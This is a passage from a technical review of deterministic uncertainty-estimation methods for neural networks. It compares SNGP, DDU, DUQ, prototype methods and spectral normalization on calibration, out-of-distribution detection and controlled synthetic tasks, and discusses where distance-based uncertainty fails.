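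| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |

Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but it depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so halving them all would not change a model's score. Postels and colleagues could not use expected calibration error because most of these methods do not express uncertainty as a probability.

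Their second measure, rAULC, also depends only on how predictions are ordered by uncertainty. Suppose a model makes four predictions, two of them right, and we sort them from least to most uncertain. If the two right ones come first, the accuracy among the first one, two, three and four predictions is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5. Dividing each by the overall accuracy of 0.5, averaging and subtracting 1 gives 0.58, the best possible result. The order right, wrong, right, wrong gives 0.33, and dividing that by the best result gives an rAULC of 0.57. A random order scores about 0. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble scored 0.833, SNGP 0.766, softmax entropy 0.708 and DDU 0.441.

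SNGP was the best single-pass method in all four tests. On CARLA it was practically tied with softmax entropy, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat it. DDU's score there was below 0.5, so it was slightly more uncertain about the pixels it got right than about those it got wrong. With the sun at its lowest, the models labelled most of the sky as a building, and the softmax model was the most confident in this error.

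SNGP also kept most of its speed advantage over dropout, taking 0.44 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 5.17 for dropout with ten runs. An ordinary network took 0.36 milliseconds.

The OOD results are less uniformly good than the paper's summary suggests. These are AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.686 |
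| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.875 |
| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.766 | 0.633 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.726 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.737 |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.752 |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.725 |

Only DCU beat the ensemble on house numbers. SNGP, MIR and DCU all beat both the ensemble and dropout on CIFAR-100. STL-10 is a questionable OOD set because nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10.

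DDU's 0.663 on house numbers is far below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported, and it varied by 0.073 between training runs. The implementations differed in several ways, including the number of features the network produced, which was 100 here instead of 640. DDU did better with CIFAR-100 as the training data, reaching 0.809 on house numbers compared with the ensemble's 0.741.

Postels and colleagues chose each method's regularization strength by its loss on held-out familiar data. For DUQ, the best penalty weight was 0, so their DUQ results do not test the gradient penalty. DUQ's AUROC of 0.843 on house numbers is close to the 0.861 that van Amersfoort and colleagues measured without the penalty.

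### Varying the strength of the constraint

Postels and colleagues tested whether stronger regularization helps by training small networks on handwritten digits at many regularization strengths. They then tested the networks on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees and computed the rank correlation between regularization strength and rAULC. The correlation was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.43 for DDU, 0.61 for SNGP and 0.96 for MIR. A stronger gradient penalty therefore made DUQ worse at ranking its errors. The signs for SNGP and DDU are harder to interpret, because a smaller spectral normalization coefficient means a stronger constraint.

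Only MIR, which has no Lipschitz constraint, improved clearly with stronger regularization. The paper reports a similar pattern for OOD detection. Postels and colleagues suspect that the Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful.

But their settings could hardly have prevented collapse. The spectral normalization coefficients ranged from 1 to 15, while the residual-block theorem needs a value below 1. The theorem also requires skip connections, which the paper doesn't mention, and the networks had three hidden layers of 100 units, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a digit. The sweep is therefore evidence about the loose constraints people use in practice, but it provides little evidence about a network that satisfies both bounds. Rotation also creates errors that no distance-aware model could flag, since a 6 turned upside down looks like the 9s in the training data.

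### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

An OOD detector should flag a foggy photograph of a horse if it is unlike anything in the training data, even if it is easy to classify. A system that predicts errors should instead flag a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, because any classifier will get many such images wrong, even if they are typical of the training data.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, made this difference precise. The best possible OOD score is the ratio p(x | out)/p(x | in), the same ratio of densities that Meinke and Hein used. The classifier does not appear in it, so two classifiers that make completely different mistakes have the same ideal OOD score. Predicting errors instead requires the classifier's expected loss at x, called its risk. Part of the risk is unavoidable, because even the best possible predictor would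 incur it. The rest is the regret:

regret(x) = risk(x) − lowest possible risk(x).

Suppose a classifier gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each and we measure its loss by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. Its risk is 0.69 whatever the true probabilities are. For an input whose true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, the regret is 0, and more data would not help. For an input whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the lowest possible risk is 0.33 and the regret is 0.37. A system that refers risky cases to an expert should treat the two inputs alike, but one that looks for inputs where more data would help should flag only the second.

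Regret is normally impossible to measure, because a dataset gives one label per image rather than the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and treated the share of labels each class received as its true probability. They ranked 14 methods, including SNGP, DDU and ensembles, once by how well their epistemic uncertainty identified regret and once by how well it detected OOD images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images. Chance variation between training runs does not explain this, since the regret rankings from two runs correlated at 0.93. Other loss functions gave somewhat higher correlations between regret and OOD rankings, from 0.22 to 0.53.

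Methods ranked nearly the same at predicting errors as at identifying regret on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.96, because the classifiers' regret was high mostly where their risk was high. A method's OOD score is therefore weak evidence of how well it identifies either kind of failure.

These distinctions partly explain DDU's poor results under corruption. Postels and colleagues scored its feature density alone, without the softmax entropy that DDU uses for ambiguous inputs, so their evaluation did not reflect its ability to recognise ambiguity. They also point out that DDU measures how common an input's features are under one fixed set of weights. Other weights might fit the training data equally well but give different predictions, and an ensemble samples this variation. SNGP accounts for some of it by treating its output-layer weights as uncertain.

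Combining DDU's two scores may not solve the problem. Paplhám and colleagues proved that the best score for any trade-off between risk and regret is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. But on the two datasets where risk and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's own estimates was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better of those estimates alone.

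### Preserving information instead of distance

Three of the methods that Postels and colleagues tested try to prevent collapse without relating distances in feature space to distances between inputs.

MIR trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from the features and adds the reconstruction error to the training loss. If two different images had the same features, the decoder would return the same picture for both, and at least one reconstruction would be wrong. After training, MIR uses a Gaussian mixture to measure the density of the features, much as DDU does. The reconstruction error penalizes collapse only among training images, so out-of-distribution images can still have the same features as training images.

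DCU uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar features to different photographs. The network therefore has to keep the information that distinguishes individual images. DCU had the best OOD scores on house numbers and CIFAR-100, but it also classified clean CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the ordinary network (94.5% compared with 88.2%). Postels and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to longer training and extensive data augmentation, which may also explain much of the improvement in OOD detection.

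PostNet learns a density of the features for each class during training. It turns these densities into counts of evidence,

α_c = 1 + N_c·P(z | c),

where N_c is the number of training examples of class c and P(z | c) is the density of the features z in that class. Far from all the training features, the densities approach zero, every count approaches 1, and the prediction becomes uniform. The training loss also rewards low counts, which spreads the features out. The method needed ten or fewer features to train stably, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52%, compared with 61% for an ordinary network.

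Whether preserved information is enough depends on the output layer. Suppose a feature extractor keeps a coordinate but shrinks it to a millionth of its size. No information is lost, but a Gaussian process with a fixed length scale, as in SNGP, is no longer sensitive to differences along that coordinate. A Gaussian mixture with fitted covariances, as in DDU, still is, because it measures each difference relative to the spread of the training data, which has shrunk by the same factor. SNGP therefore needs a feature extractor that preserves distances, while DDU mainly needs one that preserves information.

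### Learned prototypes

LDU (latent discriminant uncertainty), the method of Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, compares the features with a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes. For features z and prototypes p₁, …, p_m, a new layer computes

exp(−cos(z, p₁)), …, exp(−cos(z, p_m)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The classifier uses only these m numbers. Two extra loss terms keep the prototypes apart and stop the network from relying on just one. A small additional network learns to predict the classifier's loss on each training example, and this predicted loss is the uncertainty.

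Franchi and colleagues justify dropping the constraint with a theorem that, for random inputs, a function's outputs cluster more tightly around their mean when its Lipschitz constant is smaller. They infer that a small constant increases feature collapse. But the theorem concerns only the upper bound. Dividing all the features by 10 makes the constant ten times smaller and brings the features closer together without changing their relative distances, and adjusting the length scale undoes the change.

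LDU has its own form of collapse because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the features (1, 0) and (100, 0) give identical results. On the two-moons data, LDU's uncertainty was at first high only between the two classes. It became high around the data only after Franchi and colleagues retrained the small network on artificial outliers.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* introduces DDAR, which places a similar prototype layer before DUQ's centroids and removes the gradient penalty. The paper includes a proposition that the new layer preserves distances, but the stated inequality is again only an upper bound.

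Both papers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | LDU paper | DDAR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.803 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.851 | 0.947 |
| DUQ | 0.845 | 0.939 |
| SNGP | 0.845 | 0.940 |
| DDU | 0.820 | 0.936 |
| MIR | 0.757 | 0.912 |
| LDU | 0.872 | 0.945 |
| DDAR | – | 0.949 |

Each group's own method again scored highest. The LDU result is for 128 prototypes. LDU scored 0.813 with 32 prototypes, below all the constrained methods, and 0.848 with 16, so adding prototypes did not consistently help. DDAR's lead over the ensemble is within the variation between runs. When trained on CIFAR-100, DDAR scored 0.829, the ensemble 0.832, DDU 0.826 and SNGP 0.821. Changing the weight of DDAR's extra loss terms moved its score between 0.801 and 0.829, a wider range than the gap between DDAR and SNGP. Prototype methods therefore match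 the constrained methods on these tests but show no convincing advantage.

In the LDU paper, Franchi and colleagues also tested the constraint more directly, by training an ordinary softmax classifier with and without a Lipschitz constraint taken from invertible residual networks. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the constraint raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.803 to 0.840 and accuracy from 88.0% to 88.5%. This is evidence in its favour, although both networks were well below the 96% accuracy that other groups reached with larger ones.

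The same constraint made semantic segmentation much less accurate. The standard measure, mean intersection over union, divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over the classes. It fell from 76.8% to 58.4% on Cityscapes and from 68.9% to 54.0% on the synthetic street scenes of MUAD. On MUAD, the AUROC for pixels of unfamiliar objects also fell slightly, from 0.862 to 0.842. LDU reached 69.3% with an AUROC of 0.882 on MUAD, while an ensemble reached 69.8% with an AUROC of 0.871 but took four times as long per image.

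SNGP lost no segmentation accuracy in Postels and colleagues' tests, probably because its coefficient of 6 made the constraint much looser.

### Reading uncertainty from an earlier layer

A network usually discards information gradually, so an earlier layer may still contain what the last one has lost. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use such a layer without retraining the network:

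1. For every layer, divide the variance of the features within classes by their total variance. A ratio below 0.2 counts as collapse. For example, if two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1, a variance of 0.1 within each class gives 0.1/1.1 = 0.09, which is collapsed, while a variance of 0.5 gives 0.33.
2. Measure how accurately each layer's features classify held-out images by their nearest class mean.
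3. Choose the most accurate layer that has not collapsed, and compress its features to a manageable number.
4. Fit a Gaussian to each class to detect OOD inputs, as in DDU, and a linear classifier with uncertain weights to make predictions.

Jimenez and Katzfuss first used these measures to study spectral normalization. In a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, normalization postponed collapse until the last layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some layers before that point already classified about as well as the whole network. They also repeated van Amersfoort and colleagues' example in which the label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. With a tight bound, the last layer still distinguished inputs that differed only in the second coordinate. With a looser bound, it no longer did, but an earlier layer still could.

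This is useful evidence that the constraint changes the features as intended. But the collapse ratio uses only training data, so a layer may keep plenty of variation within each class and still map an out-of-distribution image into the middle of one class's features.

For OOD detection, the group trained on a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits and used images of clothing as OOD data. With an 18-layer residual network, DDU's density had an AUROC of 0.99 with or without spectral normalization, and the same with the earlier layer, so the test was too easy to show a benefit from either. With VGG-16, which has no skip connections, the earlier layer raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. In the residual network, spectral normalization also made predictive entropy worse at telling ambiguous digits from clean ones. The AUROC for this task fell from 0.97 to 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the earlier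 layer.

On CIFAR-10, normalization barely changed a Wide ResNet's expected calibration error, which was 0.023 without it and 0.022 with it. The earlier layer with its new classifier reached 0.005, but accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Much of this gain may come from the new classifier rather than from avoiding collapse, since Mukhoti and colleagues had already reached 0.009 by applying temperature scaling to an ordinary network.

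### What recent benchmarks can attribute to the constraint

Benchmarks usually compare complete methods, which differ in their constraint, output layer, uncertainty score and training, so a method's poor result may not be due to its constraint. DUQ, for example, has trouble with many classes, which counts against it as a practical method but is not evidence against bi-Lipschitz features. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports that DUQ classified only 1.55% of images correctly on CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species, compared with 47.17% for ordinary training. On a set of dog breeds, the figures were 12.88% and 56.35%. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* left DUQ out of its ImageNet comparison because of memory and stability problems. Postels and colleagues trace the instability to the centroids, which become noisy when there are many classes and few examples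 of each.

A comparison on brain signals has a different limitation. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, trained classifiers to recognise movements that people performed or imagined from electrical activity on the scalp. They left one kind of movement out of the training data and tested whether seven methods could detect it. These are the median AUROCs on three datasets:

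| Method | BNCI2014 | Schirrmeister2017 | Stieger2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

DDU and DUQ were close to chance throughout. But Mulder and colleagues applied spectral normalization to only one layer, and all the methods used this architecture. They also trained DUQ's output layer on fixed features, so training that layer could not change the feature extractor. The table therefore compares ways of computing uncertainty and does not isolate the effect of preserving distances. It does show that distance-based scores can fail where the signals are noisy. For many people in the study, the familiar movements received higher uncertainty scores than the unfamiliar one.

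Pretrained networks create the same difficulty. In one test, Paplhám and colleagues kept a 101-layer network fixed and trained only new output layers to estimate age from photographs of faces. Any constraint in such a test acts only on the new layers, so it cannot recover a distinction that the fixed network has already lost.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied individual parts of single-pass methods. Training the feature extractor and the uncertainty layer separately significantly improved the uncertainty estimates, as did using a more expressive extractor. Adding constraints against feature collapse could worsen the trade-off between detecting OOD inputs and classifying them correctly. For example, a network that preserves the difference between clear and foggy images can flag a foggy photo of a horse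 as OOD, but it may misclassify the horse, which it could still recognise if it ignored the fog.

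## Controlled experiments on what preserving distance achieves and where distance misleads

Measuring what a Lipschitz constraint contributes requires changing only the constraint and comparing the resulting uncertainty with the correct value. Real datasets rarely contain that value, so Wizgall and colleagues built regression tasks from functions they had drawn themselves.

### Tasks with known uncertainty

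The group kept the inputs of 13 real tables, including chemical measurements of wine and recipes for concrete, and replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones. Each task took four steps:

1. Choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over functions.
2. Draw one function from the prior, compute its values at the training inputs and add noise of known variance.
3. Train a model on the inputs and the noisy values.
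4. Update the prior with the same training data, and draw 1,000 functions from the result, called the posterior.

The 1,000 functions are a fair sample of those that remain plausible given the data. Steps 2 and 4 use the same prior, so the posterior is correct apart from sampling error. The group confirmed that the middle 90% of the posterior contained the true function's value about 90% of the time.

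Suppose that at some input the plausible functions have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.09, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the model predicts 2.4. The expected squared error is then

0.25 + 0.09 + (2.4 − 2)² = 0.50.

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty. The other two add up to 0.25 and are the epistemic uncertainty. The 0.09 would be present for any model trained on these data, while the 0.16 comes from this model's poor prediction.

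The full benchmark used three priors: Gaussian processes, sums of 200 regression trees (which give step-like functions), and small neural networks. It covered 312 conditions, with four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training inputs, and repeated each condition ten times. Each model's score was the rank correlation between its estimated and true epistemic uncertainty on held-out inputs.

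The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A version of SNGP that also predicts the noise level had one of the highest, at 0.65, while unconstrained deep kernel learning had 0.38. Every method's estimates followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, because they missed errors in the model's own predictions.

SNGP and two kinds of Gaussian process were also the best three methods under the tree and neural-network priors. Their success therefore doesn't seem to be due only to the Gaussian-process prior, under which distance largely determines the true uncertainty.

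### Spectral normalization against weight decay

SNGP and deep kernel learning also have different output layers, so the gap between them does not isolate the constraint. Wizgall and colleagues therefore tested the constraint on eight other neural-network methods. Four of these estimate uncertainty from a single network's features:

- The Laplace method puts a normal distribution over the weights of the last layer, much as SNGP does.
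- Function-space Laplace adds a Gaussian-process prior on the function that the network computes.
- DEUP trains a second network to predict the errors of the first.
- An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions.

The other four compare the predictions of several networks. They are a deep ensemble, bagging (an ensemble whose members train on different random samples of the data), Monte Carlo dropout, and SWAG, which samples weights near those reached during training.

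The group trained three versions of each method: one plain, one with spectral normalization and one with strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Weight decay was a control, because spectral normalization might help simply by restraining the weights. Thirteen tables, three priors and five repetitions gave 195 instances per method.

To measure local distance preservation, the group drew 20,000 random pairs of inputs and kept the closest quarter. They then computed the rank correlation between the pairs' distances in input space and in feature space. A value of 1 means that both spaces rank the pairs by distance in the same order. The measure ignores the overall scale of the features. It also tests whether the order of distances is preserved, which the Lipschitz bounds guarantee only when one distance is much larger than the other.

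The table shows changes relative to the plain network. The last column is the normalized network's prediction error divided by the plain network's:

| Method | Preservation, normalized | Correlation with epistemic uncertainty, normalized | The same correlation, weight decay | Error ratio, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.17 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.48 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.05 | 0.38 |
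| DEUP | +0.35 | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0.44 |
| Evidential | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0.48 |
| SWAG | +0.24 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Dropout | +0.24 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.83 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Bagging | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.75 |

Spectral normalization raised distance preservation for every method, by 0.21 on average, while weight decay raised it by only 0.01. Normalization also improved the uncertainty estimates of all four methods that use one network's features, and weight decay achieved at most about half that gain. The ensemble and dropout did not benefit, and SWAG got worse. Disagreement between networks is a different source of uncertainty and does not require any one network to preserve distances.

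Normalization also made the predictions much more accurate (last column), which may confound the comparison. Better predictions shrink the part of the epistemic uncertainty that comes from the model's own errors, leaving the spread of the plausible functions, which every method already tracked better. A method's correlation could therefore rise even if its uncertainty estimates did not improve.

The correlation with the spread alone avoids this problem because the spread does not depend on the model. Normalization raised that correlation by 0.08 for Laplace, 0.09 for function-space Laplace, 0.26 for DEUP and 0.15 for the evidential network.

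Wizgall and colleagues then used a regression to test whether distance preservation explained these gains. They predicted the change in correlation from the changes in preservation, prediction error, and depth, and from whether the network used normalization or weight decay. If normalization works by preserving distances, preservation should have a positive coefficient and the use of normalization should explain nothing further.

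Both Laplace methods fitted this pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in distance preservation was associated with an increase in the correlation of 0.40 standard deviations for Laplace and 0.51 for function-space Laplace. The remaining effects of normalization, −0.00 and −0.08, were indistinguishable from zero. Lower prediction error also contributed, with somewhat smaller coefficients. Among the normalized networks alone, preservation was still related to the correlation, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.64.

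Distance preservation did not explain the gains of DEUP and the evidential network. Among their normalized networks, the coefficients were 0.09 and −0.10, neither distinguishable from zero, even though DEUP had the largest rise in preservation. A likely reason is that both methods learn uncertainty as a network output, whereas the Laplace methods compute it from where an input's features lie relative to those of the training data.

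The regression does not establish that preservation improved the estimates, because nobody set preservation directly, and some other effect of normalization could have raised both. Deeper plain networks preserved distances less well, with a rank correlation of −0.57, and normalization restored more preservation in deeper networks. But the tuning procedure chose the depths, so something other than depth could explain these results.

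The networks did not meet the conditions of the residual-block theorem either. The group allowed normalization coefficients of up to 3 and applied a ReLU after each skip connection, which can erase differences between inputs. The benefit therefore came from preserving distances approximately, without a guaranteed lower bound.

Wizgall and colleagues suggest that normalization may matter even more in larger networks, since theirs had at most four residual blocks. The image results reported so far do not support this. In Smith and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, for example, the unconstrained network detected OOD images best. Tables are also an easier case than images. These had 4 to 21 columns, so a network did not need to compress its input as an image classifier does, and each column was a separate, meaningful quantity. All the tasks were regressions with artificial outcomes. The normalization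 study also drew its training and test inputs from the same regions, so it measured only how well a model ranks its uncertainty among fairly familiar inputs.

### How tight the bounds should be

Spectral normalization limits only how much a layer stretches distances. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, also discouraged shrinking by adding a penalty on the singular values of each weight matrix:

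max(0, λ₁ − σmin)² + max(0, σmax − λ₂)².

With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 1, the matrix diag(3, 0.05) has a penalty of 0.0025 + 4, so training lowers the 3 and raises the 0.05. Spectral normalization would lower both. The penalty can be used without skip connections, but it requires an activation function that is never flat, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

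Venkataramanan and Denzler's model is a neural process, which uses a set of labelled examples to make each prediction. It gives less weight to examples farther from the query in feature space. The formula divides the weights by their sum, so they always add up to 1. With two equally distant examples, each has a weight of 0.5 whether they are 1 or 1,000 units away. This contradicts the paper's claim that when the query is far from all the examples, the weights approach zero, which would make the model uncertain. Preserving distances therefore does not by itself make this model distance-aware, and the evidence for the model is its test results.

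The table shows some of these results for models trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Random guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.5:

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No penalty | 92.1% | 0.042 | 0.879 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 89.6% | 0.014 | 0.890 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 92.0% | 0.015 | 0.895 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 90.9% | 0.012 | 0.884 |
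| 0.8 | 1.0 | 89.9% | 0.027 | 0.891 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 89.9% | 0.031 | 0.887 |

Raising λ₁ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by two percentage points, nearly tripled the calibration error and made OOD detection worse. When both bounds are 1, the penalty pushes every singular value towards 1, and the weight matrices can do little more than rotate, reflect or project their inputs. Even this setting gave better calibration and OOD detection than no penalty, so the tight bounds removed much of the benefit but not all of it.

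The best setting guarantees almost no distance preservation. Its lower bound of 0.1 lets each layer shrink a difference tenfold, so ten layers could shrink it by a factor of ten billion. The network also reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features and then to 256, so by the dimension argument it cannot be bi-Lipschitz.

The advantage over ordinary spectral normalization is less certain. Spectral normalization had an AUPR of 0.897 in the same model, compared with 0.906 for the best of the ten pairs of bounds that Venkataramanan and Denzler tried. The other nine pairs scored between 0.884 and 0.897. If they chose the bounds based on results from this test, that choice may explain part of the lead.

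### Unfamiliar wines at familiar distances

Preserving distances helps a model detect OOD data only to the extent that distance separates OOD data from training data. To test how well it does, Wizgall and colleagues trained models on 11 chemical measurements of white wines, with artificial outcomes, and used red wines as OOD data. For comparison, they computed each wine's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the average training wine, adjusted for the measurements' variances and correlations.

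In a second test, they matched the red and white wines on distance. They sorted all the wines into 20 bins by Mahalanobis distance and kept equal numbers of red and white wines in each bin, so a score that depended only on this distance would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

| Score | All wines | Matched by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the ten nearest training wines | 0.981 | 0.567 |
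| Exact Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Laplace, normalized | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Laplace, plain | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Bagging | 0.960 | 0.639 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all the wines, no uncertainty method beat the Mahalanobis distance, which requires no neural network. Spectral normalization raised the Laplace method's AUROC from 0.933 to 0.982, but this only matched the Mahalanobis distance.

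After matching, SNGP was hardly better than chance and the deep ensemble was the best method. The matched red wines differed from white wines in their combinations of measurements, mainly in having less sulfur dioxide together with higher acidity and pH. A classifier trained on both colours still separated them with an AUROC of 0.954.

A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not have come close to that figure. In the tasks with a Gaussian-process prior, the true spread of the plausible functions was 1.36 times as large for the matched red wines as for the white ones, and using it as an OOD score gave an AUROC of only 0.643. Most of the differences between red and white wines therefore have little to do with how well the training data determine the outcome.

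The ensemble slightly overestimated the increase, with a median uncertainty 1.49 times as high for red wines as for white ones, while SNGP gave lower uncertainty for the red wines, with a ratio of 0.85. Although SNGP was the worse detector, it was much better at estimating the spread within the white wines, which were the familiar inputs. After the group adjusted for Mahalanobis distance, SNGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble.

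Distance still carries information about the matched wines, despite this result. The Gaussian process that generated these tasks used a radial basis function kernel, so the inputs affect its true spread only through the distances between the new wine and the training wines and the distances among the training wines. Distance from the average wine omits most of this information, and SNGP's learned features evidently failed to recover it.

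Wizgall and colleagues caution that a single change of dataset only illustrates the problem. Matching left just 134 wines of each colour and deliberately removed the signal that distance-aware methods are designed to use. One pair of wine datasets cannot show how often a deployed model would receive unfamiliar inputs at familiar distances.

### Far from the data but already determined

Distance can also raise false alarms. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained models on the function

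f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²).

The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin. The test points lay farther out, between 2.2 and 4 units. The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats each time u increases by 2π (about 6.28). The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84.

At a distance of 3 from the origin, u is 9. Subtracting the period, 6.28, gives 2.72, which is within the training range, so the data already contain the answer, 0.41. At a distance of 2.5, u is 6.25, which has no counterpart in the training range, so the data don't determine the answer there, even though this point is closer to them.

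Of the test points, 56.3% had a counterpart in the training data. These points were farther from their nearest training point than the others were, with an average distance of 1.16 compared with 0.82. A detector that used distance as a sign of missing information therefore ranked the points backwards, with an AUC of 0.69 in the wrong direction. Disagreement among six neural networks also ranked them backwards, with an AUC of 0.67 in the wrong direction.

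A formula-search program recovered the exact function from the training data, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ on the 56.3%. Rocha and colleagues conclude that being far from the data is different from being unanswerable. Whether the data determine an answer depends on the hypothesis class, the set of functions available to a model.

This conclusion is sound, but 56.3% is the share of points for which the data determine the answer if we assume only that the function repeats in u. If we accept the full recovered formula, it gives an answer for every point. If we assume neither, the training data constrain the answer very little at any distant point.

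A warning based on distance from the data would also have been correct for the neural networks in the test. Their average error was 4.43 on the determined points and 4.21 on the rest, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. An operator of those networks should want them to abstain on both groups. In Wizgall and colleagues' terms, the epistemic uncertainty at the determined points was high because the predictions were bad, even though the formula left no doubt about the answer. Distance was therefore useful for judging whether to trust the networks' predictions, but misleading about whether the answer was determined.

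### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, objecting that a classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these need not separate those classes from anything else. To illustrate this, Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, because training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

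This is feature collapse, and the networks in these tests had no constraint against it. A bi-Lipschitz extractor would preserve the difference between cats and dogs if their images differ enough in the chosen distance.

Their other argument applies to constrained networks as well. Even if the features capture the relevant difference, they also capture many irrelevant ones, and a general measure of distance includes them all. Suppose that familiar inputs have 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one feature. The squared distance from the centre averages 100 for familiar inputs and 109 for unfamiliar ones, but it has a standard deviation of about 15 in each group, so its AUROC is about 0.67. Measuring distance along the relevant feature alone would raise the AUROC to 0.97, but picking out that feature requires knowing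 what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on ImageNet. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from the principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, and used OOD images to choose how many to include. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in a vision transformer, the components that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others. A lower Lipschitz bound does not help and may make the problem worse, because it preserves irrelevant differences along with relevant ones.

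Describing the familiar data more accurately did not improve OOD detection either. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of a 50-layer network, as DDU does, and then gradually replaced its fitted covariances with the identity matrix. As they did so, the mixture fit the familiar data steadily worse but detected OOD images steadily better.

They also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting OOD inputs. Unlimited training data would remove all uncertainty about a model's parameters, but some inputs would still be out of distribution. They trained a last layer with uncertain weights to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer's uncertainty shrank and its OOD detection approached that of an ordinary network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed, with a million training points, that SNGP's fixed set of random features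 has the same weakness. The argument is weaker against an exact Gaussian process with a fixed radial basis function kernel, because its variance far from the data stays high regardless of the number of training points.

Li and colleagues point out that out-of-distribution detection can conflict with the purpose of a classifier. Designers want predictions to stay the same when an image comes from another hospital, but a constraint that preserves the difference between two hospitals' scanners works against this.

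### Choosing the distance

For images, the usual distance between pixel values is a poor measure of difference in meaning, as Postels and colleagues suspected. In an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, brightening every pixel value by 0.2 moves the image 11.1 units without changing its content. Repainting a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which could remove a small object, moves it at most 8.7 units.

A bi-Lipschitz extractor with L₂/L₁ below 1.28 has to keep these two distances in the same order. An extractor with looser bounds can learn to reduce the effect of brightness, but its guarantee is weaker. This may partly explain why the tightest bounds performed worse in Venkataramanan and Denzler's tests.

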